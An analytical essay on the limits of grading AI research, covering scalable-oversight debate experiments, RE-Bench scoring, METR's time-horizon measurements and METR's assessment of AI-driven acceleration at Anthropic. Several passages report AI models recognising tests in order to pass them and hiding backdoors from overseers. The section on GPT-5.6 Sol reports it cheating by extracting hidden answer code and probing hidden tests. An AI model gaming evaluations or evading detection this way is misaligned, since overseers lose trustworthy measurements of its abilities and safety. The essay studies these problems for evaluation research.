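The best-known debate experiments tested an easier problem than judging superhuman research. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But these judges lacked information, whereas experts judging superhuman research would lack ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also tested judges that were weaker than the debaters but saw the same information.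 In those tests, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels and colleagues, estimated how fast oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows. They had models of different strengths play four games against each other, then used the results to calculate how often weaker models could successfully oversee one that was 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. The success rate was 52% for debate and 10% for finding a backdoor planted in code. The games were simple and the calculation involves some extrapolation, so the exact figures matter less than how much worse oversight worked when the stronger model was hiding something.

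Another approach is to have a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic's Claude agents scored 97% on this problem, but Anthropic could calculate that score only because it had the correct answers. For research beyond expert judgment, nobody would have them, so people would have to trust that a method that worked on questions with known answers also works on questions whose answers are unknown.

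### Why safety research may be harder to grade

These methods work best when a claim comes with a number or a proof, as many claims about capability do. Claims about a model's goals, or about how it will behave when it detects no monitoring, often come with neither. Chan and colleagues suggest that automation may speed up capability research more than safety research, because a model that hides its misbehaviour makes it hard to tell whether safety is improving.

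A model can pass a test of its inclinations by recognising it as a test. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested. This precaution is sensible, but it works only if they can tell whether the model has recognised the test.

Rare failures are also hard to detect. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time. Yet a model that has a million conversations a day would fail this way about 100 times daily. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

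The contrast between safety and capability research is easy to exaggerate. Capability researchers also depend on taste, and they often wait a long time to learn whether they were right. Some methods help only in very large training runs, so small experiments can be misleading, and the real test may take months and be very expensive. Chen and colleagues have shown that researchers can measure progress on at least some safety problems. Progress on sycophancy, for instance, is probably easier to measure than the value of a new model architecture.

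But a company can test an idea for an architecture by training the model, and if the idea was bad, it can try another. With enough attempts, it can make progress even if its researchers are poor at choosing ideas. A claim that a model has no hidden goals might not be tested this way until the model is capable enough to act on any it has, when it may be too late to try again. The objection therefore holds for ordinary misbehaviour, which users would soon notice, but not for the failures that worry people most.

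If this is right, a company could have excellent evidence that its AI had become a top capability researcher, and so had reached the dangerous level, but very little evidence about whether the AI's safety research was any good. The company would then not know whether its safeguards were adequate.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system sabotages the research. Much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise, and people and AI systems might overlook the same systematic errors in it. Debate wouldn't necessarily help, because debaters with the same blind spot wouldn't dispute the error. A company's researchers may find a convincing method for aligning the next model, miss a flaw in it, and train the model believing that it is safe. If they had found no method, they would at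 least know that they had failed.

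## RE-Bench and the comparison with human experts

When a computer scores research, people can still compare AI systems with human experts after the systems outperform them. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for AI research engineering. METR first released the benchmark in 2024, and the paper appeared the following year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. AI developers and governments wanted early warning that AI could automate AI research, but existing tests either were not very realistic or did not allow direct comparison with human performance.

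### The tasks and the experts

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended tasks. In two of them, participants speed up existing code, either a script that fine-tunes a language model or a kernel, which is a small program that runs directly on a graphics chip. In the other five, they repair a model's faulty embedding (the part that turns words into numbers), use small experiments to predict good settings for a larger training run, build a language model from a restricted set of components, fine-tune the old model GPT-2 to answer questions, or write software that helps a language model solve programming-contest problems.

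Every participant, human or AI, gets a starting solution that already works, a machine with one to six H100 chips, and a way to score progress. There is no single right answer, so a good participant can keep improving the solution until time runs out.

In RE-Bench, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, or about ten per task. An agent that beats every expert on a task has therefore beaten about ten people, and possibly none of them ranks as high as a parity threshold requires.

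### How a result becomes a score

The tasks produce results in different units, such as seconds or prediction errors. To compare them, Wijk and colleagues put each on a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. The score is (*r* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*), where *b* is the starting result, *c* the reference result and *r* the participant's result. A participant who beats the reference scores more than 1. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, uses the same formula but caps scores at 1.

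The fine-tuning script, for example, takes 272 seconds at the start and 94 seconds in the reference solution, according to a copy of METR's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The formula uses the natural logarithms of these times, about 5.61 and 4.54. If someone cuts the time to 160 seconds, the logarithm is about 5.08.

- The participant's improvement is 5.61 − 5.08 = 0.53.
- The reference solution's improvement is 5.61 − 4.54 = 1.07.
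- The score is 0.53 / 1.07, or about 0.5.

On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage cuts in running time raise the score by equal amounts. The reference solution is about 2.9 times as fast as the starting one, so each further 2.9-fold speed-up adds one point, and a score of 2 would require a running time of about 32 seconds.

Ratios between scores are therefore easy to misread. On this task, scores of 0.2 and 0.8 correspond to about 220 and 116 seconds, so a script with four times the score is slightly less than twice as fast. *OWE-Bench* warns that its own normalised scores are not percentages of human capability, and the same caution applies here.

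### Results at 2, 8 and 32 hours

The tasks were hard but feasible for the experts. In 71 attempts, each lasting a full working day, they made measurable progress (a score above zero) 82% of the time and matched or beat the reference solution 24% of the time.

Wijk and colleagues compared these experts with agents running on two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

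The agents' early lead came largely from speed. They could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and they already knew a great deal about many machine-learning topics. A person with only two hours probably spends much of that time reading unfamiliar code and may not finish a first serious idea.

Most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but an occasional one was excellent. The two models each wrote kernels that ran faster than any produced by the nine experts on that task, and their approaches differed. Extra hours mostly gave agents more chances to find a good solution by luck. People gained more from extra time, presumably because they could use the first hours to learn what was wrong with their approach and the later ones to fix it.

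Both models are long out of date, but the results still show that whether AI is as good as the experts can depend on how long each side has. A threshold that refers to matching human researchers is incomplete unless it specifies the time allowed.

### Taking the best of several attempts

The human result in the 32-hour comparison was the best of four eight-hour attempts by experts who worked separately. If each attempt had a 24% chance of matching the reference, the chance that at least one of the four would do so is 1 − 0.76<sup>4</sup>, or about 67%. The true figure is lower if some tasks are much harder than others. One expert with four days could have built on her first day's work or stayed stuck on a bad idea.

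Agents benefit even more from this method because their attempts are cheap and vary in quality. If an agent has a 5% chance of finding an excellent solution in each two-hour attempt, it has a 56% chance of finding at least one in 16 attempts.

But the best attempt has to be identified, and on RE-Bench the scoring program does this. If the same agent wrote 16 research papers and one was excellent, an expert would have to read them all to find it, and choosing at random would bring the chance of success back down to 5%. So an agent's best-of-16 score is a fair guide to what it can do when a computer can score the work, but overstates its ability on other work.

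In the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind scored most RE-Bench tasks by running 24 attempts, repeatedly drawing samples of 16 and recording the best score in each sample. It used the average score for the task about predicting settings for a larger training run, because the agent can't see its score on that task and so couldn't know which attempt to submit.

Comparisons can also favour people. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours. The AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, trailed the stronger of the two on most tasks, but this compares the better of two human attempts with the average of three AI attempts. If both sides were equally good, the stronger person would still win about 70% of the time. The two people could also use Claude Code with the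 same model, so the study compared AI alone with people who had AI help. As experts come to rely on AI in their normal work, human performance without it becomes harder to measure and less relevant.

### Scores since 2024

METR has continued to use the RE-Bench tasks to measure how long a task AI systems can complete. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a web page based on METR's logs, lists the share of runs each model passed: about 1% for o1-preview, 19% for OpenAI's o3, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6.

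These pass rates measure something different from the normalised score, and they come from fairly few runs. Opus 4.6's exact rate, 97.44%, is what 38 passes in 39 runs would give. Newer models also didn't always do better, since GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 25%. But the rise from 62% to 97% in about three months is too large to explain by chance. A step this large between models could carry a system past a threshold before anyone has graded a system near it.

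In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reports that two of its staff, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, expected faster progress on RE-Bench in 2025 than occurred. Someone who had watched that slower progress could easily have been surprised by the jump that followed.

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to test whether models have reached its automation level, at which a model could replace any of Google's AI research teams. It gives each model 16 two-hour attempts on five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that require internet access. It also sets an alert threshold below the automation level, meant to warn that a model might reach that level before the next round of testing.

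In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro was substantially below the alert threshold. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives that model's average score as 1.04 and its successor's as 1.27, when running in Deep Think mode. Both averages are above the human reference solution, but Google DeepMind still found the newer model below the alert threshold. The company evidently doesn't regard beating the reference on these tasks as a sign that a model can replace a research team.

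These scores are so high partly because Google DeepMind keeps each model's best attempts. Gemini 3 Pro passed only 35% of its individual runs in METR's logs, though the two sets of tests also differ in other ways.

Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of the fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47. Google DeepMind describes this as double the human baseline score. The new script runs twice as fast as the 94-second reference solution, but the logarithmic formula gives it a score of about 1.6.

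### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's test of how much its models can speed up training code is similar to this RE-Bench task. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times, compared with 4 times for a skilled person.

Anthropic warns against relying on the size of a speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up, compared with 4-fold for a skilled researcher, therefore doesn't show that the model is 13 times as good as the researcher. Nor does it mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast, since the test used inefficient code for a small model. The company considers comparisons on the same task more informative, both between models and with a person.

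The same results look more modest under RE-Bench's formula, which uses a logarithmic scale. If the person's 4-fold speed-up counts as the reference solution, which scores 1, Opus 4 scores about 0.8 and Mythos Preview about 2.9. The logarithmic scale is not inherently more correct, but on either scale Opus 4 was slightly behind a skilled person in May 2025 and Mythos Preview was far ahead less than a year later.

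Anthropic calls this a miniature version of an experimental research loop because the model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People have already decided what to improve and how to measure it.

### What follows for grading and for parity

For tasks of this kind, the third premise is false. Wijk and colleagues could tell that two AI models had written better kernels than any of the nine experts, so their ability to grade this work extended beyond the experts' level.

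A benchmark can define the top of its scale without a human solution. For some tasks, including GPU kernels, *OWE-Bench* estimates a limit from the engineering, such as the most the hardware could do. An agent earns the full score by closing 95% of the gap between the starting solution and that limit. A scale like this can still distinguish between agents that are all better than any person.

People still have to check that a score was earned without cheating. In June 2025 METR reported that AI systems were trying to cheat on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. Scores like these are easy to notice. For example, if an agent reports that the fine-tuning script now takes two seconds, someone will check whether it still trains the model. But if the agent reports 40 seconds, it might have found a real improvement or skipped part of the work, and an expert may have to read the code to tell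 which. So the limit of expert judgment can still matter for a computed score, though checking code for shortcuts is generally easier than judging the quality of a research programme.

A model that beats the experts on RE-Bench has not necessarily reached a parity threshold. Wijk and colleagues say that their tasks are smaller in scope than real research engineering, with clearer objectives and quicker feedback, so the results may overestimate how much of that work AI can automate. The results may also underestimate it, because running an agent costs very little compared with employing a researcher, and a company could afford far more attempts than the comparison allowed.

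RE-Bench was designed mainly to support one inference, that if agents do much worse than experts given the same time and equipment, they probably can't automate the experts' work. A high score wouldn't show that they can, because an agent could outperform the experts on all seven tasks and still lack some ability that research requires.

The gap can be wide. Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every RE-Bench run, yet in February 2026 Anthropic concluded that it couldn't fully replace even an entry-level researcher. Anthropic admitted that the judgment was difficult, and it could have been wrong, but results for the newer Opus 4.8 support it. In the two shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and still produced papers that the experts firmly rejected.

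RE-Bench's most obvious omission is choosing what to work on. METR picked the seven problems and decided what would count as progress, so no participant had to decide whether a faster fine-tuning script was worth having. Anthropic says large gaps remain between its models and people in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

That omission may matter less for judging the danger of automated AI research than for judging whether AI matches human experts. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes incrementally, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, AI that excels at well-specified engineering could greatly speed up progress even while people still choose the problems.

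RE-Bench was most useful to developers while models did badly on it. In November 2025 Google DeepMind reasoned that a model with low scores was unlikely to speed up AI progress meaningfully, because the tasks are only a narrow subset of what AI researchers do. That reasoning is much weaker for a model that averages 1.27. The benchmark therefore became much less useful for ruling out a meaningful speedup once models scored about as well as its human experts. The coincidence argument predicts trouble at this level, but the cause was the narrowness of the tasks, since the scoring program could still grade the models' solutions as well as before.

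## Task horizons and the limits of human-timed tests

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, on a much larger set of tasks than RE-Bench's seven. The time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how fast AI is approaching the ability to do research by itself, but in the first half of 2026 it stopped working for the strongest models. This supports the coincidence argument if it happened because experts could no longer judge the models' work, but not if METR only ran out of suitable tests.

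### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR now has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, including five from RE-Bench. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years of experience to finish as fast as they can (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, the geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. For the remaining tasks, METR relies mainly on expert estimates.

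A model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In the model that METR (2026) describes, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

*h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*, which is *h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

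Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 1. Its chance of completing a 24-hour task is 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. Its 80% horizon is 8 × 1/4, or 2 hours. With a slope of 0.5 and the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would be only 30 minutes. Real models have shallow slopes too. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over 1 hour.

Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a model with an eight-hour horizon doesn't work alone for eight hours. It also can't necessarily do what an employee does in a day, because METR's testers come to each task without background, like a newly hired contractor, and somebody who knew the code would need less time. The 50% success rate averages very uneven results. On tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results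 on the rest.

### How fast horizons have grown

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated task horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

The later values aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones because METR corrected a mistake in March 2026. METR's calculation had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January values predate this correction. But the mistake can't explain the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because it probably inflated the figure for Opus 4.5.

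Estimates of how long horizons take to double depend on which models METR includes and which tasks it gives them. METR expanded its set of tasks in January, with these results:

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Expanded 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the period since 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. The differences further down are large, since a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. METR gives no confidence intervals for the figures for the period since 2024, which are also based on the fewest models. A later METR results file, relayed on Poleg's dashboard, covers 26 models up to April 2026 and gives a doubling time of 188 days overall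 and 129 days since 2023. The best-supported doubling time for recent years is therefore about four months.

Doubling a time horizon doesn't always take the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems have almost as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the easier range early, so it didn't create a false impression of recent acceleration. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, horizons grew from 3.5 minutes to 60, doubling about every six months. From then until Opus 4.5, they doubled in under four months on average, although each doubling was harder.

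The human times could also be wrong. If they are all twice as long as they should be, so is every horizon, but the doubling time is still correct. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about human times and found that doubling times never moved by more than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

That is reassuring about the trend unless the errors grow or shrink with task length. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR consistently overestimates the length of these tasks, horizons grew less in 2025 than they appeared to. ErnestScribbler couldn't test a related possibility, that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

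### How METR ran out of tasks

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the model fails. By early 2026, it had few tasks left that the best models failed. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people at least eight hours, five take at least 16, and none takes more than 30. Only five of those 31 tasks have measured human times. METR estimates the times for the rest, and it found that such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length only about 80% of the time.

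The result for Opus 4.6 shows how fragile METR's measurement had become. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate as 11 hours 59 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, and almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. For example, Opus 4.5 had never passed the task of fine-tuning GPT-2, but Opus 4.6 passed it every time. The scores may well be genuine, since Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks and the model is generally good at optimisation problems, but a handful of tasks still accounted for nearly five hours of the horizon.

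METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, which kept it above 50% for longer. With more long tasks, METR would have had enough data near the horizon that failures on short tasks would have mattered less.

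In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR called the expanded set nearly saturated. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The AI critic Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that models have exhausted the test only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right that a model that fails one attempt in five has not mastered the tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at only four hours.

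But switching to a stricter level doesn't fix the test, because METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve, fitted to the same scarce data. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. If errors made 2% of tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

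### The three horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies to improve a score. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

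| How METR treats cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. The choice of scoring rule can therefore change the estimate by as much as about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

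None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

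The wide range seems to result mostly from a shortage of tests and an unsettled scoring rule. People could do all the tasks in a few working days. METR's staff recognised the cheating they found, and nothing in their account suggests that Sol's solutions were too advanced for them. They could have narrowed the range considerably with more long tasks and tests that were harder to exploit. Such tasks are expensive to build and time, so the obstacle is money and planning rather than expertise.

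Still, expert judgment plays a larger part than the automatic scoring suggests. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then decide which to rescore. Any cheating they miss counts as success, so a model that cheated more subtly would get a longer horizon. Sol's open misbehavior reassured METR somewhat, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

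The supply of tests also depends on what people can grade. A program can score a few hours of well-defined engineering, but a research project that takes months rarely has a single correct result for a program to check. To keep extending the measure, METR will need either long projects that a program can score, which are rare, or experts who can judge open-ended work.

METR has started to use longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Both appear in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of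 them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These graders design evaluations for a living, so this comes close to testing whether experts can judge work at their own level. They evidently had no trouble rejecting work below that level. But METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from clearly below it a year ago. As models approach the graders' own standard, the results will depend more on exactly where the graders set the bar. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish.

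METR lost its measurement in June mainly because of its tests and scoring rules, but replacing it makes METR more dependent on expert judgment. The failure therefore gives the third premise little support, though the difficulty of replacing the measurement gives it somewhat more.

### What METR could still conclude

Although METR had no reliable horizon for Sol, it concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. The lowest of the three horizon estimates, 11.3 hours, fits this, since it is about level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

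The conclusion was probably right. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's investigation of Anthropic five months later found that human researchers still controlled AI development there. If so, one of the main instruments for tracking automated research failed while full automation was still some way off. On the single scale of ability, METR lost a possible source of W before AI had reached parity, for reasons largely unrelated to G.

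It is less clear that the tests failed before AI reached every threshold that matters. Anthropic's threshold also covers dramatic acceleration, and thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra interprets the November findings as showing that AI has already crossed that line. The tests may therefore have failed only a few months before AI crossed it, or at about the same time.

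METR's fallback is also weak when a warning matters most. A long-term trend helps predict where an ordinary new model will fall, but it can't show that a particular model has jumped far ahead. Outsiders also couldn't easily check the reasoning, because METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

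The failure is a direct problem for the proposal that OpenAI halt when a model's horizon passes two months. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, so the threshold would be 334 hours, more than ten times as long as the longest task in the set METR used for Sol. Sol's horizon was either about 3% of that threshold or possibly above it, depending on the scoring rule. A company forbidden to cross the threshold would have a strong interest in which rule the evaluator chose.

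### Passing a test and doing usable work

Many critics think that horizons were misleading even when METR could measure them well. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that they reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are too artificial. He points to differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues themselves listed. These include that every task is scored automatically and none requires working with others. Few punish mistakes or make participants economise on a limited resource.

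Automatic scoring probably biases the results in the models' favour. If a program can grade a task, a company can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, so models get a lot of training on the kind of work that METR can test. They get less training in judging whether a result is worth having or whether a colleague could build on it.

The cleanest way to measure this bias is to grade the same work twice, once with a program and once with people who judge it as a whole. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when it replaces automatic scoring with holistic judgment. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between benchmarks and ordinary work, because only the grading changes. Code can pass every test and still need extensive repairs before anyone can use it. OpenAI has found that apparently finished assignments in its own research can also contain mistakes that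 take people substantial work to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Naam estimates the total gap between benchmarks and real work. From company data, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 80% horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

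Those ratios overstate the bias in the test. Naam compares the company data with horizons projected for new models from a general capability index, not with horizons that METR measured. The companies also time tasks by how long their own experts would take, and those experts may be up to ten times as fast as METR's outside testers. If they are ten times as fast, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold. That is still large, and it is consistent with OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports a 46% success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour tasks in October, when benchmark horizons had long passed 16 hours.

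As with RE-Bench, a test that overstates models' abilities can still rule out a model that does badly on it, but METR had almost run out of tasks that the best models fail. Holistic grading would make the tests harder and more realistic, provided the graders can tell which work is good.

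## How the 2026 acceleration at Anthropic was judged

In August 2026, two months after its time-horizon test broke down on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR sent staff into Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic was also deciding whether its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research. In February it had said they had not reached the old entry-level threshold. In August it said they had not reached the current one, and in November it said they had.

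### The February and August judgments

When Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 capability threshold, it relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. Its February risk report also drew on in-house research tests and on monitoring for signs of acceleration. None of this evidence was public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, though METR had seen some of it through other work with the company.

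METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

METR's other criticism, which turned out to matter more, was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. AI that can't replace an entry-level researcher may still help her and everyone senior to her work much faster. Anthropic's current threshold covers this possibility in a separate clause on acceleration.

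Anthropic applied that clause in August. In its public report, it said that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace, and that Claude wrote a large majority of the code Anthropic merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The confidential version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible.

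METR read both the public and private versions of the report. From the private figures, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

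METR was right to object. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and a rule-out is supposed to be confident. Anthropic's private evidence supported only the weaker claim that its models were at about the threshold, perhaps slightly under it. Its researchers knew this, so the problem in August was less their judgment than what the company published.

The next public figures came in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7 times.

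### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The company also gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and its spending on running AI agents. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

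The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

If Epoch's index works as intended, a ratio of its slopes is the right measure to compare with Anthropic's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about the same number of points to the index. Doubling the annual gain in points would then correspond to doubling the rate of progress as Anthropic defines it.

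METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence it could not publish. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreement within METR's team, although most of the staff on the project accepted the central conclusion.

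METR had reasons to expect less acceleration. Its report, which uncutnews copied in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, other inputs would have to grow remarkably to speed progress up. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. It is therefore unlikely that METR simply found what it was looking for.

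### Whether the index shows a real acceleration

The 1.9 depends on which models METR includes. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. That jump was certainly large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in index score between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, two months apart, into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. That would take a horizon of 12 hours to about 87. (This is a projection from the index, not a measurement.)

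Three unreleased models make it harder to argue that progress jumped only once. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes new models of this kind. If progress had returned to its old pace after Mythos Preview, adding later models should have lowered the estimate. These models are the strongest evidence for a lasting acceleration, but also the hardest to check, because nobody outside Anthropic can run them.

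Different analysis choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so comparing them would hide some of Anthropic's progress. The published evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. The difference matters because 1.4 is well short of the threshold and 1.9 is almost at it.

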